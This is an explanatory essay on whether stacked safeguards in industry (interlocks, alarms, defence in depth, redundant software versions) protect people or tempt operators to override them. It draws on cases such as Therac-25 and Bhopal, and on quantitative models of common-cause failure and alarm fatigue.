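# Do stacked safeguards around automated systems protect, or do they encourage operators to override them?

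## What stacked safeguards are, and what it means to override one

Stacked safeguards are several protections against the same hazard, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers use them in reactors, aircraft, hospital equipment and factory machinery. Adding another layer may not make people safer, because people who work with safeguards every day get used to them and sometimes switch them off.

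A computer-controlled milling machine, which follows a file of instructions to drive a rotating cutter through metal or plastic, is an ordinary example of stacked safeguards. SafeWork SA's *The importance of guarding on Computer Numerical Control (CNC) Machines* (2026), a factsheet from South Australia's workplace safety regulator, describes several of them. An interlocked door stays locked until the moving parts stop, and state law prohibits restarting the machine with its guarding off. Employers must train the machinists, and supervisors should step in when they see unsafe work. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Machining centre* adds daily checks, which the employer records, and regular inspections by a competent person. If the machine also has a warning light above the door, about half a dozen separate safeguards protect the operator's hands from the cutter.

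People bypass safeguards anyway. SafeWork SA describes a worker who was trapped inside a machine and broke several ribs after somebody overrode the door interlock. In the first four months of a campaign on machine guarding, the regulator issued 15 notices for missing or overridden guards.

### What each kind of safeguard leaves to the operator

A safeguard, or layer, is anything added to a system to prevent or limit harm. Safeguards differ mostly in how much discretion they leave the operator.

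A rule depends entirely on the operator. "Do not reach in while the cutter turns" works only if the machinist remembers it and chooses to obey. A warning also leaves the choice to the machinist, but it supplies information at the moment of choosing. *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, classes an alarm as a full safety system when it sounds because something has left its expected range and the operator must then take the safety action. The operator is then part of the safeguard, so if she ignores the alarm, the safeguard has failed even though the alarm worked.

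An interlock takes the choice away from the operator. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for interlocked guards, defines it as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally while a guard is open. Its control is narrow, though. ONR points out that once the conditions are met, an interlock does nothing further until someone next requests the action it controls. A door switch also can't detect whether the machinist has loaded the wrong program, only whether the door is shut.

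With a human checker, a second person decides whether the operator can go ahead. For instance, before plant staff remove part of a protection system from service, ONR suggests an independent check by a designated person who has the authority to halt the work. A checker who can only comment is closer to a warning.

A run-time monitor is a separate component that watches a controller while it operates and can warn, block or take over. The closest equivalent in a nuclear plant is the protection system, the instruments that measure the plant's state and trigger a safety action when a reading passes a pre-set limit. An operator can ignore a monitor that only warns, but she may have nothing left to decide if the monitor takes over.

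ONR prefers engineered safeguards to administrative ones where reasonably practicable. In practice, this means preferring safeguards that depend less on what people choose to do, though people can still choose to override them.

### Override, bypass and habitual approval

An operator overrides a safeguard by proceeding, in a particular case, against what it advises or enforces, as when the machinist sees the warning light and carries on. Bypassing a safeguard means taking it out of service, for one task or permanently, as when the machinist disables the door switch and runs the machine open. Habitual approval involves no defiance. A supervisor who has to sign each request for work inside the guard signs every one without reading it.

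Studies often count these together, and the terms for them are inconsistent. ONR lists six terms in use at nuclear sites, including bypass and override, and warns that one plant's "veto" may be another plant's "bypass". For ONR, a bypass is normally a facility that designers build in and managers control strictly, while an override is a manual action that stops an automatic one, and is dangerous enough that ONR does not want it available in safety systems. ISO has a separate word, "defeat", for any reasonably foreseeable action that makes an interlock inoperative or bypasses it. The South Australian factsheet uses "overridden", "bypassed" and "disabled" more or less interchangeably.

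Whether an action is called an override or a bypass matters less than how long the protection is gone and who knows about it. An override leaves the safeguard in place for the next case, while a bypass removes it for every later case and every later worker, including those nobody told. The trade-press report *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes a machinist who almost lost a finger while clearing metal shavings from a milling machine. An inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that someone had disabled the door interlock at least two years earlier.

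A missing safeguard can go unnoticed for two years because a safety system acts only when something has gone wrong, so removing it doesn't disturb normal work. ONR compares this to removing a tightrope walker's net, which doesn't change the walk. Often it takes an inspection to discover that a safeguard is missing. SHP's *Safety guards were “deliberately defeated”, court hears* reports that an HSE inspector found deliberately defeated interlocks on four machines at one engineering firm. Habitual approval is even harder to detect because the signatures are all in order.

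### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Stacking safeguards comes from the military strategy of defence in depth, which meant delaying an attacker with several lines of defence instead of relying on one strong line. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces the nuclear version to a March 1956 letter from W. F. Libby, acting chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, to a member of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Libby described three tasks, though he did not call them defence in depth. They were to recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, to design and run the reactor so that such accidents are acceptably improbable, and to protect the public by containment and isolation if one happens anyway. A 1957 study of major reactor accidents, known as WASH-740, used the phrase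 "multiple lines of defense" for the reactor vessel and the container around it.

In an example from Drouin and colleagues, a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one, however much effort goes into perfecting that one engine. Having several engines is called redundancy. Using engines of different types, called diversity, makes the ship safer still, because a fault that stops one type may not affect another. Diversity guards against common-cause failure, where one cause disables several safeguards at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now defines defence in depth as multiple independent and redundant layers, so that plants never rely exclusively on any one of them.

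That definition depends heavily on the layers being independent. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, an official task force on its lessons wrote that any level of prevention has limited effectiveness because of unanticipated interactions among systems and operators and "undetected common modes of failure". Drouin and colleagues also find that the NRC has not used the term consistently over the years. Its definitions do not make clear whether duplicate equipment within one system counts as extra layers, so two competent engineers could count different numbers of layers in the same plant.

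The best-known model of stacked safeguards is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to a 1987 conversation between Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, about a book Reason was writing. Wreathall drew overlapping planes to represent defence in depth, which he knew from his work, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, proposed the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s. The most familiar version appeared in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

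*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The defences include engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and anaesthetists, and procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all.

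Reason gave two origins for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, as at Chernobyl, where the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and procedure writers build in, such as untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures, and they may go unnoticed for years. So on Reason's account, a layer of protection can itself create a hole. People tend to leave out this idea when they reproduce the drawing without the text.

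Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. If a bad manager weakens training, maintenance and supervision together, the holes do not line up by chance. *Hot cheese*, a proposed replacement for the model, reports complaints that the original is simple and static. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, argues that Leveson and another critic, Sidney Dekker, got the model wrong. Reason's own concession in 2006, which Larouzee and Le Coze also quote, matters more here than this dispute. He said that no crucial experiment could refute the model and that he never meant it to be scientific at that level. An investigator can draw any accident as a row of holes, including one that an extra slice helped to cause, so the drawing cannot show whether the next slice is worth adding.

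### The two claims

One claim is that each layer catches what the others miss. If so, adding a layer lowers the rate of harm by an amount that depends on how well it works and how independently of the others it fails.

The rival claim is that adding safeguards changes how operators behave. People dismiss or bypass a safeguard that interrupts their work or gives false alarms. They come to rely on one that usually works, and check less carefully than they would without it. When there are several safeguards, people feel less responsible because each can assume that someone else is checking. If these effects are large enough, they reduce or cancel the benefit of the new layer.

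The political scientist Scott Sagan made a well-known case for the rival claim after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security. Added guards can introduce a common cause of failure (a new guard may be working for the thieves), guards may shirk because others can do the job, and an organisation that feels better protected may take bigger risks. The design writer Don Norman agreed in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), saying that many attempts to improve safety or security, by experts as well as amateurs, weaken the systems they are meant to help.

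Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the mechanisms and added some, such as guards who stop feeling like valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that such effects had appeared at some American plants after the NRC ordered tighter security. He argued that this shows the need to think carefully about how many guards to hire, a point he noted Sagan had conceded, but does not show that extra guards are useless.

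Bunn's point seems right, and it applies beyond guards. Both claims can be true of the same safeguard. A door interlock might prevent ten injuries a year but make machinists careless enough to cause two more. The shop should then keep the interlock and try to prevent the other two. Arguing that a safeguard can reduce harm, or that it can increase it, doesn't establish the size of the net effect.

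### What would count as evidence

Measuring the net effect of a safeguard requires comparing the rate of harm with and without it, for the same hazard, similar work and similarly trained people. The comparison must also last long enough for habits to form, because a one-week trial will show what an interlock blocks but not what machinists do once they are tired of it. The count has to include harm that the safeguard itself causes. ONR gives the example of a seat belt buckle, which designers build so that its most likely failures leave it fastened. This is safe in a collision but dangerous if the car then catches fire.

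Two generations of a radiation therapy machine provide a rare, unplanned comparison of similar systems with different hardware safeguards. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the computerised Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the manufacturer let the computer run and supervise the equipment, and left out some of the hardware interlocks and other physical protections that already existed. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators connected with deaths at Tyler, Texas, but it still had hardware interlocks. *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that these interlocks mitigated the consequences of the error.

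The same error did much less damage with the layer in place, which strongly supports the first claim, at least for this error. However, the two machines differed in other ways, and nobody would have compared them if patients had not died. The second camp could also cite Leveson's report that the manufacturer's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the two machines shared some software routines, and that this emerged only after a bug related to one of the accidents turned up in the Therac-20. If an interlock stops an error from causing harm without alerting anyone, there is no injury to prompt a search for the error.

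Most of the available numbers are much further from the ideal. Override rates are the most common, since computers log them automatically, but they are easy to misread because the warning with the higher rate can be the one operators handle more safely. Suppose one warning sounds 1,000 times a month and only 10 of those alarms signal a real hazard. If operators dismiss the 990 false alarms and heed the other 10, their override rate is 99% and nobody gets hurt. Suppose a second warning sounds 10 times, each time for a real hazard, and operators dismiss it twice. Their override rate is only 20%, but two people are in danger.

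An override can also be the safe choice. ONR is suspicious of overrides, but it accepts that an operator may use one to prevent an unsafe condition when something else on the plant has failed. Habitual approval distorts override rates in the other direction, because a supervisor who approves everything has an override rate of zero. Bypass figures can mislead too. The milling machine with the disabled switch had a bypass rate of 100% for at least two years, so the rate did not distinguish days when its operator was hurt from days when he was not. The 15 South Australian notices give a count of violations but not the number of machines, which is needed to calculate a rate.

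Accident reports record harm but little else. By the time an investigator arrives, every layer has failed, so every report contains failed safeguards and many contain an override. Suppose 80 of 100 reports on machine injuries mention a defeated interlock. If 20% of machines in the trade run with defeated interlocks, and get the same use as the rest, those machines have sixteen times the accident rate of the others. If 80% run that way, the interlock has made no visible difference. The reports would look the same in both cases. The higher figure is not far-fetched. According to the trade summary *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, managers, supervisors and operatives in the research presented in HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* all regarded defeating interlocks as the norm.

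The missing cases are the ones where things went well. Reason borrowed the phrase "a dynamic non-event" to describe reliability. People keep a system safe by making constant small adjustments, and their success rarely draws attention. Nobody opens an inquiry when a locked door prevents a machinist from losing his hand, or when an operator overrides a faulty shutdown and the plant keeps running safely. Reason's remedy was a culture in which staff report near misses without fear of blame. That recovers some of the missing cases, but it depends on workers admitting that they broke a rule even when nothing happened.

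## How much protection an extra layer adds

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how much protection a stack of safeguards provides. They start with how often an initiating event happens, such as a cooling pump stopping, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. Purdue University teaches the method as a simplified event tree. At each layer the sequence either stops or continues, and an accident happens only on the branch where every layer fails. According to AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, the method became much more popular after a 2001 book on it.

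### Multiplying the layers

Suppose a plant loses its cooling once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The control system fails to correct the problem one time in ten. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The estimated accident rate is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year,

or one accident every 100,000 years. Without the automatic shutdown, the estimate would be one accident every 1,000 years, so the shutdown makes the plant a hundred times safer.

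No plant has been observed for 100,000 years, so the estimate comes from multiplying rougher figures that it may be possible to check. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, describes the result as an order of magnitude built from powers of ten. That is usually precise enough to decide whether a plant needs another layer. The more serious errors come from assuming that every layer is switched on and that the layers fail independently.

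If staff bypass the shutdown 17% of the time, it fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest, so its failure probability is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.01, or about 0.18. The accident rate rises about 18-fold. A better shutdown system would hardly help, since staff would still bypass even a perfect one 17% of the time.

A shared cause of failure reduces protection more. Suppose one cause disables all three layers 2% of the time, or about a week a year. Any loss of cooling during that time becomes an accident, which adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 accidents a year, about 200 times the original figure. The table also shows the effect of then adding a fourth layer that fails one time in ten.

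| Situation | Accidents a year | One accident every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three independent layers, always in service | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Shutdown bypassed 17% of the time | 0.00018 | 5,600 years |
| One cause disables all three layers 2% of the time | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Same cause, plus a fourth layer that it also disables | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Same cause, plus a fourth layer that it cannot disable | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |

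The fourth layer cuts the accident rate tenfold unless the shared cause disables it too, in which case it adds almost no protection. Anyone estimating how much a new layer adds should therefore ask first what could disable it along with the others, and then how reliable it is.

### When one cause disables several layers

The common cause of a failure can be mechanical, as when an aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, but it can also be human. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019) describes a 1999 explosion at a plant that processed alumina slurry, which tended to solidify if it stopped moving. To keep production going, staff ran the pressure control in manual mode, bypassed the high-pressure interlock and disabled relief valves that had leaked. When part of the plant lost power, the pressure rose until a vessel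 ruptured, and the explosion injured 29 people. Multiplying the failure probabilities of those three layers would have given a misleadingly small number, because staff had the same reason for defeating all of them.

Operators create a similar difficulty even when they follow the rules. Layer of protection analysis requires every layer to be independent of the process control system, but the operator often performs both control and protection tasks (HSE, 2016). A tired operator who opens the wrong valve may also have to answer the alarm. HSE calls it problematic to demonstrate that the two tasks are independent.

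HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined studies of fuel storage tanks after the disaster at Buncefield, an English fuel depot where a tank overflowed. The reviewers found that analysts treated dependencies between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently and did not deal adequately with human factors.

Engineers often model shared causes with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its duplicates. If each component fails with probability q, then the probability that two duplicates both fail is approximately

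βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The term βq covers the shared failures, and the squared term covers the cases where each component happens to fail on its own. If q is 0.01 and β is 10%, the probability that both components fail is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if they were independent. A third duplicate lowers the probability only to about 0.001, and no number of further duplicates can bring it below βq.

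The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause always disables every duplicate, and engineers have to estimate β from joint failures they seldom see. Still, it shows why diversity matters, since a backup of a different type may lower the chance of joint failure below the βq floor.

### Programs that failed together

Software is a harder case because a program doesn't wear out. If it gives a wrong answer to some input, an identical copy will give the same wrong answer. One proposed solution is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the chance of several failing on the same input is tiny.

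John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a 1984 experiment, which they published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults everywhere. The researchers then ran a million more test cases and compared every program's 241 results per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

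Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently (a figure implied by the paper's test statistic). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together surprisingly often. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and a program written at Irvine, on the other side of the country, failed in all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, less than one joint failure would be expected. The Irvine program was more than 99.9% reliable by itself, but as a backup for the Virginia program it would have made an error of its own every time it was needed.

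The students made some of the same mistakes because parts of the problem were harder than others. When the researchers asked which parts had been the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

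The second program still prevented most failures. The published counts work out to about 700 failures per million cases for an average program, and about 13 per million in which both programs of an average pair failed together. Adding a second program therefore cut failures roughly 54-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the cut would have been about 1,900-fold, which is about 36 times larger.

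The experiment has limits, most of which Knight and Leveson acknowledge. It used one problem, small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers. The two researchers say the result may not extend to other programs and doesn't show that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the technique still criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

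Later work mostly made the problem look harder to fix. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would probably do little to reduce the faults behind the joint failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, because the failures are too rare to count.

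The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write them cheaply. The lower cost removes the old objection that this approach is expensive, but it does not make the versions fail independently.

### Why lost layers stay lost

So far we have treated each layer's failure rate as fixed. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, argued that stacking layers raises those rates over time. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he called this the fallacy of defence in depth, but added that special management precautions can avoid it.

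He starts from the fact that people are very reliable when their mistakes show immediately. Drivers survive rush hour in Paris because they see each error at once and correct it. In a plant with many layers of protection, several things have to go wrong together before anything visible happens. If a technician leaves a valve shut after maintenance, the plant runs exactly as before, so the mistake stays in place and later ones add to it.

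People at a plant all try to save money and effort, and they quickly see how much of each they have saved, but they get no feedback about the protection they are using up. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, concludes that when cost pressure dominates, the defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time". Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on which defences other people have already weakened, perhaps in another department. He cites the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where separate parts of a shipping company each made decisions that looked sensible locally, and no one in daily operations was likely to see how those decisions combined.

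On this view, an accident is a common-cause failure that takes years to develop, rather than a coincidence of independent failures, because the same pressure has been acting on all the layers. Extra layers can even make the problem worse, since each one allows the plant to tolerate one more loss without symptoms.

Rasmussen explains convincingly how layers of protection can decay unnoticed, but his evidence that this effect dominates is weaker. He relies largely on inquiries into famous disasters, which leave out the plants that kept their defences in good order, so he doesn't establish how often layers decay.

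### The protective systems at Bhopal

The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India is one of Rasmussen's examples. It stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of it, and the reaction sent a cloud of gas over nearby housing. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* reports about 2,000 deaths within a short period and tens of thousands of injuries. More people died over the following years, and the exact total is uncertain.

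The plant had several defences against such a reaction. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which draws on the report by Union Carbide, the plant's parent company, gives a timeline of how the plant lost them.

In June the plant shut down the refrigeration that normally kept the tanks at around 0°C, and the contents warmed to between 15°C and 20°C. Staff also disconnected the temperature alarm and never reset it for the warmer tank, so no automatic warning would sound if the contents began to heat up. On 23 October, when the plant stopped making the chemical, staff put the vent gas scrubber's circulation pump on standby, so someone had to start it by hand. The scrubber neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda. The flare tower, which should have burned off any remaining gas, was out of service for maintenance. HSE says it had been out for about three months, but the company's report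 doesn't give a start date.

By the night of the accident, four protective systems were off or degraded, and the plant still held tonnes of the chemical. The pressure in the tank was 1.1 bar at 10.20 p.m. A new shift came on at 10.45 p.m., and at 11 p.m. an operator noted a pressure of 1.7 bar. He assumed this was fine because it was within the normal range. A temperature alarm on the tank might have alerted him to the problem. Just over an hour later, the pressure gauge had reached the top of its scale.

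Accounts differ on the scrubber. According to HSE, staff tried to switch it on but it was not operational. According to Union Carbide, a supervisor started the pumps and the flow indicator showed nothing, although later investigation suggested that the caustic soda was flowing. Union Carbide, which had an obvious interest in how people understood the accident, also suggested that someone might have added the water deliberately. The source of the water matters less here, because the plant had already lost much of its ability to contain the reaction. Loss Prevention Bulletin likewise attributes the scale of the disaster to the gradual degradation of well-designed safety measures.

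Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace some of the trouble further back, to a series of changes that each solved an immediate problem. The builders saved money by using carbon steel for the vent pipes instead of stainless steel. Carbon steel rusts, but a constant flow of nitrogen was supposed to keep moist air out. Then staff stopped using the transfer pumps, presumably because they were unreliable, and used nitrogen pressure to push the methyl isocyanate out of the tank. To build up the pressure, they had to close the vent valve, which interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the pipes. The pipes rusted, and rust makes methyl isocyanate form a solid that clogs pipes and stops valves from sealing. So staff began washing the pipes with water, even though it was critical to keep water out of the tank.

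Bloch and Vaughen infer that an attempt to flush a clogged vent valve probably let the water in, though Union Carbide disputed this. Their account of the dependencies is valuable even if they are wrong about that final step. The same workaround that made the water necessary had also made the valves separating it from the tank unreliable. Rating the valves and the washing procedure separately could not have revealed this connection.

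Bhopal also complicates Rasmussen's argument in one respect. Losing the safeguards had no effect on production, as he would predict, but the losses weren't secret. EPSC's *Safety system not working* (2022), a training sheet from a European process safety organisation, states that people knew the flare was not working. Staff had switched the refrigeration off on purpose. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, they seem to have missed that a hazard remained after production stopped. A safeguard can therefore stay out of service even when people know about it, if nobody has to treat the loss as urgent.

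### Making the loss visible

If the trouble with stacked safeguards is that people don't notice when one is gone, an obvious solution is to alert them. Rasmussen proposed decision-support tools that warn managers when somebody violates a condition the plant's safety depends on, along with an index of how safe the plant currently is. He also thought that trying to shorten the life of hidden faults would do more good than trying to prevent them.

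A simple calculation shows how much frequent testing can help. Suppose a layer works for two years, on average, before somebody disables it. If the plant tests the layer once a year, it stays disabled for about six months on average and is missing 20% of the time. If the plant tests it every fortnight, it stays disabled for about a week and is missing 1% of the time. If there are three such layers and people disable them for unrelated reasons, all three are missing together 0.8% of the time with yearly tests, or about three days a year. With fortnightly tests, this happens less than a millionth of the time.

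Persuading people to disable the layers 26 times less often would have the same effect, but scheduling a test is usually easier than changing what hundreds of people do under pressure. Rasmussen also thought that organisations neither can nor should stop adapting their procedures, so some losses are inevitable.

AIChE's advice after the alumina explosion is less ambitious than Rasmussen's tools and easier to follow. It says staff should test critical safeguards, tag and log any that are out of service, tell facility management, and use a formal temporary procedure with other protection in place during repairs. AIChE adds that a real hazard should normally trigger a safety system less than once a year. If it happens more often, the process design may be flawed.

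These measures address a good part of Rasmussen's objection. They would have exposed the milling machine whose interlock was disabled for two years. They are less effective when everybody already knows that a safeguard is missing, as staff at Bhopal knew that the flare was out of service. In such cases a log entry helps only if it triggers action, for instance under a rule that the plant must empty its tanks if both the flare and the scrubber are unavailable. That rule is another safeguard that people can override, and following it costs money every time. Rasmussen noted that a separate safety organisation has no visible results when it succeeds, which makes it an early target for budget cuts.

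### A break-even condition

The arithmetic can include people's reactions. The condition below is derived from the multiplication above, not from any study.

Suppose that a plant has an accident rate R, and that a proposed new layer fails with probability p. If nobody changes their behaviour, the new accident rate is pR. Now suppose that people do react to the new layer, perhaps by taking more risks or by neglecting the older layers, and that this multiplies the remaining risk by k. The accident rate becomes kpR. The layer reduces harm only if this is less than R, which means that

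k × p < 1.

A layer that fails one time in ten (p = 0.1) still helps unless people's reactions to it make everything else ten times worse. A layer with a p of 0.86 stops only 14% of the hazards that reach it, so a worsening of about 16% is enough to cancel its benefit. The worry that safeguards backfire is therefore much more serious for weak safeguards than for strong ones. If the layer also causes accidents directly, as a seat belt buckle does if it traps someone in a burning car, those accidents count against it too, and even less worsening is enough to cancel its benefit.

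The relevant p is the probability that the new layer fails in cases where the existing layers have already failed. For the pair of programs at Virginia and Irvine, that probability was 1, even though the Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall. Adding it would therefore have been harmful if behaviour had worsened at all. Time out of service also raises p. If a layer has a p of 0.1 but people bypass it 17% of the time, its effective p is about 0.25, and a roughly fourfold worsening of behaviour would cancel its benefit.

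A tenfold worsening sounds far-fetched in a plant with one safeguard, but it is easier to reach in a stack because the effects of staff reactions multiply, just as the layers' failure probabilities do. Suppose the plant with three layers gets a fourth that fails one time in ten, and staff, feeling safer, let initiating events become twice as common and miss the alarm three times as often. Then k is 6, k × p is 0.6, and the new layer still cuts accidents by 40%. But if staff also start bypassing the automatic shutdown 17% of the time, k rises to about 107, and the plant has more than ten times as many accidents as it did with three layers.

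The arithmetic in this example assumes, but does not show, that people respond to a new layer by becoming less careful about everything at once. There is at least evidence that k can be above 1. Busby and Hughes (2003), in *Effects That Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, analysed reports of 50 accidents in oil drilling and identified 116 barriers that had existed or should have. Some of these barriers had prompted the behaviour that defeated them. In one case, designers made a heavy watertight door close slowly so that nobody would be caught in it. Because the door was slow, people in a hurry opened it only partway, which removed the extra time, and it crushed an operator.

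Busby and Hughes also write that barriers work more often than not. Their sample can't be used to estimate k, because it contains only accidents.

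## Why operators dismiss warnings

Warnings are usually easy to add and to ignore. Doctors at some hospitals override more than nine in ten of the warnings they get while prescribing drugs. This is often reasonable because the warnings are wrong or repeat what the doctor already knows. Adding more warnings tends to make matters worse.

### How extra warnings weaken each other

Suppose one case in every 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector sounds in 95% of hazardous cases and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are hazardous, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the 99,900 safe cases, which adds 4,995 false alarms. So only 95 of the 5,090 warnings are true, or about 1.9%.

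This percentage is the warning's predictive value. It is low even though the detector is fairly good, because safe cases outnumber hazardous ones so heavily that a small false-alarm rate produces most of the warnings. The same arithmetic applies to other warnings, including drug alerts and the approval prompts in AI coding tools.

Now suppose that designers add four more detectors, each as good as the first, and that all five make errors independently. The operator gets a warning if any of them sounds. Together, the five detectors miss almost no hazards. However, all five stay silent in only 77% of safe cases (0.95⁵), so about 23% of safe cases now raise at least one warning. Only about 0.4% of the cases with a warning are hazardous. The four extra detectors catch five more hazards but also produce about 17,600 more false alarms.

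| Arrangement | Hazards caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 safe cases | Share of warnings that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Five detectors, any one can warn | almost 100 | 22,600 | 0.4% |
| Five detectors, three must agree | 99.9 | 116 | 46% |

In the last row, the operator gets a warning only when at least three of the five detectors agree. Nearly half of the warnings are then true, and the system still misses only about one hazard in 860. So extra detectors don't have to flood the operator with false alarms, as they do when each one can sound its own alarm. Real detectors would do worse, because their errors are seldom independent, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs. If the same harmless event triggers three detectors, the operator still gets a false warning.

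The stack in the middle row raises detection from 95% to almost 100%, so it helps only if operators still act on warnings at least 95% as often as before. If they used to act on every warning and now ignore one in ten, the share of hazards they deal with falls from 95% to 90%. Operators could plausibly start ignoring that many, because the stack produces more than four times as many false alarms.

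### Answering alarms and trusting silence

Operators also draw conclusions from a warning system's silence. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that people's trust in the system has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. An operator complies when she acts on an alarm, and she relies on the system when she relaxes because there is no alarm. She can do one without the other. A machinist who has had a hundred false alarms may ignore the next one and still assume the machine is safe whenever the light is off.

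Extra detectors add false alarms, which gives operators less reason to comply with an alarm, and reduce misses, which gives them more reason to rely on silence. With the single detector above, about one in 19,000 silent cases is hazardous. With five detectors, it would be fewer than one in two billion if the detectors failed independently. An operator who ignores most alarms and trusts the silence is therefore responding sensibly to these rates. Her response becomes dangerous if a single cause silences all five detectors, because by then she has stopped looking for hazards herself.

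Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that people answer alarms less often when fewer of them are true. Some people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, answering about 30% of them when 30% are true. Others answer nearly all of them or nearly none. Matching works badly when true alarms are rare. With the single detector, an operator who matched would answer about one warning in 54. Unless she could tell which warnings were true, she would deal with only about one in 54 of the hazards it detected.

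In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), participants saw a coloured cue, green for safe or red for danger, before some numbers appeared. The researchers varied how valid the cues were and how often the red one appeared. Participants learned to ignore cues with little or no validity and to use only the highly valid ones. But having cues at all also changed how much risk participants took in general, so a warning that everybody ignores may still affect behaviour.

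People do not always discount bad warnings enough. Research summarised in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* suggests that some people keep relying on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even though they would do better without it. Even a highly reliable aid can give mostly false alarms. The detector above is right in 95% of cases, yet 98% of its alarms are false.

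Whether an operator should ignore a warning that is usually false depends on how long it takes to check and how much harm the hazard could do. At a predictive value of 1.9%, she has to check about 54 warnings to find one hazard, which takes almost an hour if each check takes a minute. That hour is well spent if someone could lose a hand, but not if the hazard could only scratch a part. With five detectors sounding separately, finding one hazard takes 227 checks, or nearly four hours.

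### Why better operators get worse warnings

The predictive value of a warning also depends on who receives it. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, pointed out that skilled operators prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning. The detector's error rate on safe cases stays the same, so a larger share of the warnings they receive is false. Meyer and Bitan demonstrated the effect in an experiment where people controlled an industrial process.

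For example, suppose two operators run identical machines with the detector described above. The careless one lets 10 cases in 1,000 become hazardous, and the careful one lets only 1. About 16% of the careless operator's warnings are true, compared with 1.9% of the careful operator's. If both respond sensibly to their warnings, the careful operator will override far more of them, and a manager who judges the two by their override rates may discipline the careful one.

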